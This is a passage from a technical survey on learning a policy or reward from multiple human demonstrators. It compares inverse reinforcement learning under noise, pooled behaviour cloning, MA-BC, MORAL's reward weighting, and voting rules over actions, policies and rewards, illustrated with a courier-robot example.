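where w* is the true reward and ηᵢ is random noise, drawn independently for each expert from the same distribution. Each expert behaves optimally for its own weights, and the agent sees one recorded run from each. The paper defends the assumption with an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls. Speakers of a language share a grammar but make slips, and people may similarly share moral rules that they follow imperfectly.

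The first theorem concerns any policy that matches the experts' average feature totals. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does this, and so does maximum-entropy learning, which picks the reward that makes the recordings most likely if experts choose better behaviour exponentially more often. The benchmark is the uniform mixture, which selects one expert at random and follows it to the end. Let k be the number of features, e the permitted error and p the permitted chance of failure. Each feature lies between −1 and 1, and w* has length at most 1. If the policy's totals are within e/3 of the average over the recorded runs, its true value is within e of the mixture's with probability at least 1 − p, provided that

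number of experts ≥ 72 k ln(2/p) / (e²(1 − γ)²)

length of each run ≥ ln(3√k / ((1 − γ)e)) / ln(1/γ).

This follows from linearity, as it did for a single expert. With two features, a discount of 0.9, an error of 1 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 53,000 experts, but only 36 steps from each. Noothigattu and colleagues expect some applications to have that many experts, and mention an earlier system for ethical dilemmas that learned from 1.3 million people.

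How good is the uniform mixture, though? If μ* is the best policy's totals and μᵢ is expert i's, then expert i's shortfall under the true reward is

w*·(μ* − μᵢ) = wᵢ·(μ* − μᵢ) − ηᵢ·(μ* − μᵢ) ≤ ‖ηᵢ‖ ‖μ* − μᵢ‖.

The first term on the right of the equals sign can't be positive, because expert i's policy is the best one for wᵢ. Small noise in the weights therefore causes only a small loss, even if it changes the expert's behaviour completely. The paper's second theorem bounds the expected loss of the mixture by a quantity of order

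k√u + ν√(k/u) + b/√u,

where u is the average squared noise per feature, and ν and b describe how heavy the tails of the squared noise are. It requires the noise to be independent across features, with tails that are not too heavy. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the bound is of order kσ. The paper has an example in which the loss really does grow in proportion to the number of features.

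Under these assumptions, averaging can beat intersection. Suppose the true weight is t = 0.8, and 100 couriers have weights scattered around it with a standard deviation of 0.2. We would expect about 81 to take A, 17 to take C and 2 to take B. A robot that averages their behaviour gets about 8.1, close to A's 8.4. But there is an 82% chance that at least one courier takes B. If the designer declares a slack of 2 for everyone, one courier taking B is enough to exclude every t above 0.625, including the true one, and the robot then takes C and gets 7. Intersection needs a slack large enough for the worst expert in the group, whereas one unusual expert hardly changes an average.

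But the average doesn't approach the optimum as experts are added. If t* = 0.5 and a third of the couriers take each route, the mixture is worth 6.33 no matter how many couriers there are, while C is worth 7.

Can any method do better with the same data? Not in the worst case. For any continuous noise distribution that is independent and identical across features, Noothigattu and colleagues construct a task in which no algorithm is guaranteed to beat the uniform mixture, even if it knows exactly what share of experts follows each policy. The task resembles the courier's town. There is one state with three actions, a compromise and two extremes, with features

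(0.5, 0.5), (1, −δ/2) and (−δ/2, 1).

The true reward weights both features equally, which makes the compromise the best action. Changing δ changes how many experts choose the compromise, and at some value exactly a third of them choose each action. The construction then adds more features that repeat this pattern with the actions in a different order. With these features, a different true reward makes a different action best, but the experts still split into thirds. Because the data are identical in both cases, the algorithm has to give the same answer even though the best action differs.

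This limit also applies to the intersection method if the designer declares the same slack for every expert, because the method is then another rule for turning the experts' behaviour into a policy. Different slacks can help, but only by supplying information that isn't in the behaviour, such as which experts are better.

Outside such constructions, better answers are sometimes possible. Suppose as many couriers take A as take B, and a few take C. If their weights scatter symmetrically around a true t, then that t must be 0.5, so C is best even if almost nobody chose it. Noothigattu and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for tasks with one state, assuming normal noise. For any candidate w, the noise model predicts the share of experts Q(w) who would choose each action. The algorithm finds the w whose predictions best fit the observed shares q, by minimising

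−Σ qₐ log Q(w)ₐ.

The problem is convex if, for each action, the differences between its features and those of the other actions are linearly independent. This requires at least as many features as there are alternatives to an action. In simulations with 500 experts, the algorithm recovered the best action every time over a wide range of settings, including some where very few experts chose it. The algorithm failed when the noise was very large or when the range of weights favouring the best action was extremely narrow. The paper leaves open how to handle tasks with more than one state.

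### Cloning a pooled dataset when goals conflict

Noise around a shared reward is a poor description of two drivers who want different things. For Pareto-optimal experts of that kind, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning on pooled data can fail even with unlimited recordings. The proof uses one state that repeats forever and three actions with these rewards on two objectives:

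- action 1: (1, 0)
- action 2: (0, 1)
- action 3: (5/6, 5/6)

One expert always takes action 1 and the other always takes action 2. Cloning an equal mixture of their data gives a policy that takes each half the time and averages 1/2 per step on both objectives. Action 3 averages 5/6, so the clone loses 1/3 per step, or

1/(3(1 − γ))

in total, on every objective at once. With γ = 0.9 the loss is 3.3, out of a highest possible total of 10. The courier's town has the same structure, but the loss there is only 1, because C is less attractive.

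A larger or more expressive model wouldn't help, since the clone already reproduces the data perfectly. No method that only imitates can find action 3, because no expert took it. The theorem counts against averaging behaviour, but it doesn't apply to averaging rewards. An agent that knew both experts' rewards and added them would give action 3 a total of 5/3 and the others 1, so it would choose action 3.

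Sheebaelhamd and colleagues' own remedy is an imitation method, so it doesn't look for the compromise. It aims to recover each expert's policy separately while sharing as much data as possible. They call it Multi-Output Augmented Behavioral Cloning, or MA-BC:

1. Find every state where the recordings show two experts taking different actions.
2. Put the data from all the other states into a common dataset.
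3. For each expert, clone a policy from the common dataset together with that expert's own recordings.

For the two drivers, the common dataset might cover stopping at red lights and staying in lane, while the agent would learn when to overtake from each driver's own data. It ends up with two coherent ways of driving instead of one that overtakes at random.

The method works well if experts with different goals still agree in most states. A theorem in the paper gives some reason to expect this. If two deterministic policies are neighbours on the Pareto front and differ in m states, we can change one into the other in m steps, one state at a time, without leaving the front. This is possible because neighbours are both optimal for some common weighting of the objectives. Under that weighting, both policies' actions are optimal in every state, so any policy that combines them is optimal too.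 But two experts from opposite ends of the front needn't be neighbours, and may disagree almost everywhere.

The error bound shows how much sharing helps. Let N be the total number of recorded state–action pairs and Nᵢ the number from expert i. Let S_same be the number of states where all the experts agree and S_diff the number where they don't. On average, the policy for expert i falls short of the Pareto front by at most

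(Cᵢ S_same/N + S_diff/Nᵢ) / (2.72 (1 − γ)²),

where 2.72 stands for Euler's number, and Cᵢ is the largest ratio between how often expert i visits a state and how often the pooled data do. Cloning each expert alone gives the same bound with all the states divided by Nᵢ.

Suppose ten experts disagree in 50 of 1,000 states, and each provides the same amount of data. If the experts visit all states equally often, C is 1 and the bound is about a seventh of the bound from each expert's data alone. But if expert 1 relies on a state that none of the others visit, C rises to 10 and the advantage disappears, because experts can only help each other in states they all visit.

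Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also prove a lower bound for any method that learns one policy per expert from a fixed dataset. Some two-objective task forces an error of at least the order of

max( Cᵢ S_same/(N(1 − γ)²), S_diff/(Nᵢ(1 − γ)) ).

On this basis they describe MA-BC as minimax optimal, meaning that no method has a better worst-case rate. The two bounds scale the same way with the number of states and the amount of data. However, the second term of the lower bound has one fewer factor of 1 − γ in its denominator, which leaves a tenfold gap in that term when the discount γ is 0.9.

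The experiments fit the theory. In three small simulated tasks, each with two experts who each cared about only one objective, the pooled clone stayed at a distance from the Pareto front however much data it had. Clones of the separate experts approached the front, and MA-BC did so faster. MA-BC's advantage grew when the starting position was more random, which made the experts' paths overlap more.

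Another experiment used a simulated quadcopter, with one expert that flew fast and another that saved energy. In a continuous task, two experts never visit exactly the same state, so the method uses another expert's data when the states are within a set distance and the actions are similar enough. Allowing a large distance helped when recordings were scarce but introduced errors when there were more. The best distance shrank as the dataset size grew from 40 to 100. This version has no guarantee, and the similarity test used the experts' true controllers, which a designer wouldn't normally have.

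In the courier's town, MA-BC returns one policy that takes A and one that takes B. It avoids the bad average by not combining the experts where they conflict, but someone still has to choose the robot's policy.

### When many poor experts outweigh a good one

Kim and colleagues compare intersection with two methods that fit one reward to everyone's data. The first is maximum-entropy learning, where the designer can set a reliability β for each expert. A higher β means the expert chooses the better action more consistently. The second learns from rankings. It assumes that the higher the reward of one demonstration relative to another, the more likely people are to prefer it. Kim and colleagues prove that both methods can go badly wrong on data where the intersection method's error bound is arbitrarily small.

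For maximum-entropy learning, the proof uses two actions, of which the first is better. One expert nearly always takes the first action and has a slack close to zero. Several poor experts always take the second and have a slack of 1, which permits any reward on the paper's scale, so the intersection method ignores them. Maximum-entropy learning adds up the evidence from all the experts, and as long as β is above zero, enough poor experts will make it rate the second action higher. If β is 1 for everyone, two poor experts are enough to make the second action look better by more than 0.5, where the largest possible difference is 1. If β is 5 for the good expert and 0.1 for the others, the proof requires 95 poor experts.

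The ranking example has three actions. A good expert always takes the first, which is the best, two mediocre experts mostly take the second, and a bad expert takes the third. The data contain three comparisons, each ranking one of the other experts above the bad one. Two of these comparisons favour the second action and one favours the first, so the method puts all the reward on the second.

Both examples show that the number of experts of each kind can lead a likelihood-based method to the wrong answer, but they strongly favor the intersection method. In the first, the designer has declared which expert is good. In the second, the good expert has a slack of zero, so the designer has in effect specified the best policy. The ranking method is also given no comparison between the good expert and the mediocre ones. If the mediocre experts rarely take the best action, adding those two comparisons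 would make it choose correctly.

Kim and colleagues also ran maximum-entropy learning on their portal test and on a second version with increasingly skilled experts, the twentieth of whom knew every portal. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy falls short under each learned reward.

| Test | Method | One expert | Twenty experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one portal | Joint set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
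| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Each knows one more than the last | Joint set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

These are averages over 20 random maps. The maximum entropy result is nearly flat because one expert goes through at any portal's entrance while the other nineteen walk past, so portals appear not worth using in the pooled data. This majority does not affect the joint set in the same way.

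In the test with five arithmetic tools, the joint-set method scored the correct response above the flawed one 70.2% of the time, averaged over one to five experts. Maximum entropy, which was fitted to the pooled data, did so 32.3% of the time, worse than the 50% a constant reward would get.

Kim and colleagues designed these tests to match their theorems. They included specialists in the portal test to satisfy the coverage theorem, and they supplied the slack. More importantly, they gave their method a baseline policy that maximum-entropy learning didn't receive. In the tool test, the baseline used a placeholder for every tool, which comes close to labeling placeholders as bad, while four of the five experts' entries for any given tool are placeholders.

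The results for a single expert suggest that this help mattered. With one expert there is nothing to intersect, yet the joint-set method already reached 64% in the tool test, far above the average for maximum entropy. We therefore can't attribute the whole difference to intersection. The improvement as experts join is better evidence for it, especially in the portal test, where the joint-set method improved ninefold while maximum entropy hardly changed. A fairer comparison would give both methods the baseline and include an average of separately learned rewards, which Kim and colleagues didn't test.

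### Learning how much each reward should count

If the experts want different things and the agent must still follow one policy, it can learn a reward for each expert and ask someone how to weigh them. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, do this in two stages. The agent first learns a separate reward network from each expert's demonstrations. It then repeats a loop:

1. Start with a probability distribution over the weights on these rewards, and train a policy on the average weighted sum.
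2. Show a person two of the policy's recorded runs and ask which is better.
3. Update the distribution, assuming that runs with a higher weighted reward are more likely to win.

The agent asks about pairs of runs for which either answer would rule out a large share of the remaining weights. Before it starts, it divides each expert's reward by the size of the return that a policy imitating that expert achieves, so that a reward with large numbers doesn't dominate.

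One theorem in the paper connects averaging rewards with averaging behaviour. It covers agents that get a bonus for acting randomly. For weights λᵢ that sum to one, the agent's policy minimises

Σ λᵢ KL(π ‖ pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the distribution of runs that expert i's learned reward predicts, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. When the environment isn't random, the solution is a geometric average of the experts' predicted behaviour: multiply the probabilities, each raised to the power λᵢ, and rescale.

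For the couriers, the geometric average is very different from a lottery. Suppose they have t = 0.8 and t = 0.2 and choose routes slightly at random, as in the MIRD example. Pooling their runs gives route C a share of about 20%. The geometric average gives C 58%, and A and B 21% each, because a route scores badly if either courier would almost never take it.

Peschl and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid where an agent could deliver packages, help people, clean tiles and avoid breaking vases. One expert helped people and the other cleaned, and both avoided vases. The designer supplied a reward for deliveries. With 25 comparison questions per training run, the agent learned policies that closely matched most of the trade-offs the researchers asked for. The match was noticeably worse when a tenth of the answers were random. A program answered all the questions, so the test doesn't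 show how well the method would work with people.

In another test, the researchers used only the two experts' rewards and always preferred the run that broke more vases. The agent still learned to break fewer, because both learned rewards penalised breaking vases. When all the rewards rank one outcome above another, a weighted sum with non-negative weights cannot reverse that ranking, which is an instance of Harsanyi's third condition. Peschl and colleagues note that this protects against unsafe behaviour only if every expert's reward leads to safe behaviour.

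Where the experts disagree, the person who answers the questions decides. If expert 1 answered for the couriers, the robot would learn to put most of the weight on expert 1's reward and take A. The method needs a single person to answer, and the demonstrations can't determine who that should be.

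## What voting does with the same demonstrations

An agent can also give each expert a vote. The couriers could vote on which way to turn at each junction, on complete routes, or on the reward the robot should plan for.

Suppose two couriers have t = 0.8 and a third has t = 0.2. By their own weights, the two fast couriers value A at 8.4, C at 7 and B at 3.6. The quiet courier values B at 8.4, C at 7 and A at 3.6. Here are three ways to count their votes on routes:

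| Route | Plurality | Borda | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Plurality counts how many couriers took each route. Borda gives a route two points for each first place and one for each second place. Under approval, each courier votes for every route worth at least 7 to them. Plurality and Borda pick A, and approval picks C.

The joint set with a slack of 2 also leads to C, and would do so whether there were two fast couriers or two hundred. If one of the fast couriers had been a quiet courier instead, plurality and Borda would have picked B.

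The result of a vote also depends on which routes are included. Suppose the town adds two slightly worse copies of C, with totals (6.9, 6.9) and (6.8, 6.8). Nobody would choose either, but every courier ranks both above their last choice. With five routes, Borda gives A 4 + 4 + 0 = 8 points and C 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, so C now wins. The result of approval voting depends instead on the threshold. If couriers approve only routes worth at least 8, A wins by two votes to one.

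### Voting on actions

In an action vote, the agent considers what each expert would do in its current state. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, study an agent that can ask the experts this as it goes along. Each expert answers with one action, drawn from that expert's probabilities for the state. The expert's margin is the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely actions. An expert who goes left 90% of the time and right 10% has a margin of 0.8, and one who goes left and right equally often has a margin of 0.

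The majority-of-confident-experts rule, from a 2012 paper by Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan, counts only experts whose margin exceeds some threshold, and the agent takes the action that most of them prefer. This rule suits specialists, such as one chess player who knows openings and another who knows endgames. The intersection method would learn little from either player, because a player who loses most games needs a very large slack.

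Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm models each expert's probabilities and asks for advice only when errors in its models could change the vote. Its benchmark is the policy π* that applies the voting rule to the experts' true probabilities. Over many episodes of H steps, the agent's total regret relative to π* is, with high probability, at most of the order of

H Σ Nₕ(ε) + (H/ε²) Σ Rₘₕ,

leaving out logarithms and a constant for the noise model. Nₕ(ε) counts the episodes in which π* would face a close vote at step h, meaning one that errors of size ε could overturn. Rₘₕ is the accumulated prediction error for expert m at step h, and for simple models it grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. The bound holds for every ε, so we can use the one that makes it smallest. If π* rarely faces close votes, the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. Close votes in states that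 π* would never reach don't count.

But π* need not be a good policy. Suppose five couriers have to get a parcel across a river. At the depot, three of them would drive to the bridge and two to the ferry. At the bridge, the three who chose it would cross and take three different streets, while the other two would turn back. Turning back therefore wins with two votes, since each street gets only one. The robot drives to the bridge, returns to the depot, where the vote is the same as before, and repeats the trip until the episode ends, although any of the five couriers would have delivered the parcel. Counting only confident experts doesn't help if all five are confident. The regret bound still holds because it only compares the robot with π*, which makes the same trips back and forth.

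This happens because turning back wins with fewer than half the votes. If the winning action had more than half the votes at both steps, at least one courier would belong to both majorities and would take that path. With three steps, majorities no longer guarantee this. Suppose there are three shortcuts and each of three couriers takes a different pair. Every shortcut wins by two votes to one, so the robot takes all three, which no courier did. If the battery lasts for only two shortcuts and the recorded state leaves out the charge, the robot gets stranded.

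The algorithm also needs experts who can answer questions. Sekhari and colleagues prove that when experts are noisy, an agent that has only recordings may need on the order of 2ᴴ recordings for a task with H steps, which is about a million when H is 20. The courier robot can't ask questions, so the regret bound doesn't apply to it.

Sekhari and colleagues ran experiments on cartpole with one, two, three and five experts. Each expert played the best action when the cart was within a particular range of distances from the centre, and acted at random elsewhere. The agent followed whichever expert its models estimated to be most confident. With several experts, it outperformed the best of them. It also outperformed MAMBA, a method that follows the expert who would earn the most by taking over from the current state. MAMBA never solved the task with two or more experts, because none of them could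 balance the pole alone. However, the experts in this test were confident exactly where they were right, and an expert who was confidently wrong would have misled the agent.

### Voting on whole policies

Voting on complete policies avoids the shuttling, because every courier would rank shuttling last. But the ballot would be too large, since even a 10-by-10 grid has about 10⁶⁰ deterministic policies. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) solves this by measuring volumes instead of counting policies.

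They represent each policy by the share of time it spends on each state–action pair. The shares that policies can achieve form a polytope. For expert i and any value v, let

Fᵢ(v) = volume of the policies worth at most v to expert i ÷ volume of all policies.

Fᵢ(v) is the rank of a policy worth v to expert i, from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best. Multiplying an expert's reward by ten or adding a constant to it doesn't change any ranks. Experts therefore can't gain influence by having rewards on a larger scale, as they can when an agent sums the experts' rewards.

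The usual voting rules apply directly to policies. An expert can approve every policy above a certain rank, and a policy's Borda score is the sum of its ranks. In the courier's town, the policies are all the mixtures of A, B and C, which form a triangle. Couriers with t = 0.8 and t = 0.2 both rank C above 71% of the triangle. C's Borda score is therefore 3 × 0.708 = 2.125, while A scores 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. C wins, although A won when the vote included only the three pure routes.

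Volumes depend on how the designer describes the task. If the map listed A as two identical parallel streets, more of the volume would lie near A, and the Borda winner would take A about 45% of the time and C otherwise.

Alamdari and colleagues also adapt two rules designed for fairness. One chooses the policy whose lowest rank among the experts is as high as possible. With ℓ state–action pairs, some policy always has a rank of at least

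(1 − 1/ℓ)^(ℓ−1)

for every expert, however many experts there are. This is never less than 1/e, or about 37%. The proof uses the centre of mass of the polytope. By a theorem of Grünbaum, any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex body leaves at least a share 1/e of the volume on each side. No higher guarantee is possible in general, because ℓ experts might each want a different one of ℓ actions. The couriers' town has three actions, so the guarantee is 44%, and C does better with 71%. Like intersection, this rule doesn't depend on how many experts share a view.

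The other rule, the proportional veto core, does take into account how many experts are on each side. A group with a share x of the experts can block a policy if its members all prefer some set of alternatives that makes up more than 1 − x of the volume. Suppose there are nine fast couriers and one quiet one. The quiet courier can block A, the worst policy by that courier's weights. The nine can block C, because they prefer 29% of the triangle to it and need only a little over 10%. The mixtures of A and C that no group can block use A between about 41% and 62% of the time.

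Both fairness rules need only a modest number of volume estimates, which a randomised algorithm can produce in polynomial time. Plurality needs no volumes but is harder to compute. Alamdari and colleagues show that finding the policy that is optimal for the most experts is at least as hard as finding the largest group of people in a network with no conflicts between them, and that even approximate solutions are hard to find. Approval is also hard when experts approve only policies ranked above a threshold of 7/8 or higher, and whether Borda is hard is an open question. For these rules, the paper uses mixed-integer programs, which are often fast in practice but are not guaranteed to run in polynomial time.

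The experiments use a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time. Each agent cares about some of the warehouses, and the researchers put the agents' rewards on different scales. The table shows the Gini index and Nash welfare of the agents' returns, after rescaling each agent's return to run from 0 to 1. A lower Gini index means more equal returns, and Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns.

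| Rule | Gini, 5 agents | Nash, 5 agents | Gini, 10 agents | Nash, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the rewards | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Maximise the lowest return | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Maximise the lowest rank | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

Sampling 500,000 random policies to estimate the ranks took up to two hours, and each rule then ran in under ten minutes. The comparison favours the voting rules, because the two rules at the top of the table used the unscaled rewards while the measures used rescaled returns. Rescaling the rewards before adding them would have been a fairer test.

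Alamdari and colleagues assume that the agent knows each expert's reward exactly, apart from its scale and zero point, but demonstrations reveal less. If the couriers' weights were 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, they would take the same routes as before, but C's Borda score would fall to 1.97 and A would win. Borda over the three pure routes is more reliable here, because every t above 0.625 gives the order A, C, B.

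### Voting on rewards

Sometimes the agent needs a single reward that ranks options as the experts would collectively rank them, including options they haven't seen. Developers commonly train language models with such a reward. People compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits one reward to all the comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, the probability that someone prefers X to Y is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is X's reward minus Y's.

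Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, treat this fitting as an election. Each voter ranks the options by a linear reward, and the result must be a linear reward too. They check it against two axioms:

- Pareto optimality: if every voter ranks X above Y, the fitted reward does too.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some linear reward agrees with the majority on every pair of options, the fitted reward gives the same ranking.

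They prove that Bradley–Terry can violate both, and so can any method in a broad class that minimises a convex loss, even with complete rankings from every voter. For example, suppose four options have these features:

P = (2, 1), Q = (1, 1), R = (0, 0), R′ = (−0.001, 0.0005).

Two voters have weights (1, 3) and rank the options P, Q, R′, R. A third has weights (−1, 0) and ranks them R′, R, Q, P. All three prefer R′ to R. Fitting Bradley–Terry to all their comparisons gives weights of roughly (0.35, 0.17). These weights rank R′ just below R, which violates both axioms.

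Adding the three voters' own weights gives (1, 6), which ranks R′ above R. All three voters rank them this way, and a sum with non-negative weights preserves any ranking that everyone shares. So the problem comes from fitting a reward to comparisons, and a designer who knew each voter's weights could avoid it by adding them.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain why this happens in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. When voters disagree about a pair, a large difference in reward produces a high loss whichever option is rated higher, so the disagreement keeps the weights small. With the weights limited, the fit prioritizes comparisons that are frequent or involve very different options, because these reduce the loss most. R and R′ are so similar that ordering them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss.

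A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily ensure Pareto optimality. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer whose fixed width is two or more. Better data can help. Under suitable assumptions, a linear fit satisfies Pareto optimality in an idealised case where comparisons have equal length and cover all directions in feature space evenly, though the fit can still contradict the majority.

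Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. An option's Copeland score is the number of other options it beats in head-to-head majority votes. The rule fills the ranking from the top, each time placing the remaining option with the highest Copeland score for which some linear reward can still produce the ranking so far and match every unanimous preference. Checking this takes a small linear program for each option, so the rule runs in polynomial time. It satisfies both axioms. If most voters rank an option first, the rule does too, and moving a winner up in someone's ranking never makes it lose. Matching unanimous preferences has to be an explicit requirement because, as Ge and colleagues prove, no rule that uses only the majority's preference on each pair can guarantee it with linear rewards.

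For the three couriers, A beats both B and C by two votes to one, so this rule and any other that satisfies pairwise majority consistency will rank A first.

The rule assumes that each voter's ranking comes from a linear reward, but real rankings may not. With one feature and options at 0, 1 and 2, for example, no linear reward puts the middle option first. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) therefore add a separate adjustment to each option's linear reward, and use a linear program to find the smallest total adjustment that satisfies both axioms. If majority preferences form a cycle, the program drops some of them but keeps every unanimous one. This total measures how far the voters' preferences are from anything a linear reward can express, much as the missing slack measured how far the couriers were from sharing a weight.

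A new response has no adjustment, so the agent must score it with the linear part alone, which may break the axioms. A second program also penalises violations by the linear part. On a dataset of real people's preferences, the resulting reward produced about 16% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry fit. Nasipuri and colleagues also point out a wrong parameter value in Ge and colleagues' impossibility proof, but correcting it doesn't affect the result.

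### Counting heads when goals differ

If the experts want different things, there is a good case for counting votes. Suppose 99 couriers have t = 0.8 and one has t = 0.2. A plurality vote picks A. Intersection with a slack of 2 picks C, which is worse than A by 1.4 for each of the 99 and better by 3.4 for the other courier, judged by their own weights. This gives one courier's wishes as much influence as those of the other 99 together, which seems hard to justify. Voting also doesn't require a slack or a shared true weight, and no shared true weight exists here.

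But plurality would also pick A if the split were 51 to 49. Compared with C, 49 couriers would then lose 3.4 each and the other 51 would gain 1.4 each. An agent that maximized the sum of their rewards would pick C. If we don't trust comparisons of reward between people, this sum is weaker evidence for C, and the proportional veto core is a reasonable compromise.

Voting also requires a decision about who gets a vote, since the residents who want quiet have none. Voters may misrepresent what they want, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that they can sometimes gain by doing so under every reasonable deterministic voting rule with at least three possible winners. Alamdari and colleagues expect a similar result for votes on policies, but point out that manipulation would be difficult if the agent infers rewards from behaviour, because an expert would have to do the task differently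 to change the vote.

### Counting heads when experts only err

If the experts share a goal, votes are useful only as evidence about what is best, and they can be good evidence when the experts' mistakes are independent. Among the 100 couriers whose weights scattered around a true weight of 0.8, one who took B was enough to make the intersection method go wrong. In a plurality vote, that courier has one vote in a hundred, so the robot would almost certainly take A and get the full 8.4.

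Condorcet gave the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. If each of 101 couriers independently has a 60% chance of choosing the better of two routes, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each has only a 40% chance. We can't tell from the votes alone which case we are in. And if the couriers all learned from the same trainer, their choices may not be independent, and the majority may be no more reliable than a single courier.

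If the true weight is t = 0.5, all three couriers chose the wrong route, and plurality and Borda over the three routes pick A instead of C. Adding more couriers in the same proportions doesn't correct this, but intersection with a slack of 2 leads to C.

Voting by itself gives no bound on how much value the agent loses under the true reward. If every expert is within ε of optimal in the agent's environment, the winner of a plurality vote among demonstrated policies loses at most ε, because at least one expert followed that policy. This bound comes from the slack, which the vote doesn't use. It doesn't extend to votes on actions, as we saw in the example of the robot at the bridge. It also needn't hold for Borda or approval voting, which can select a policy that no expert demonstrated.
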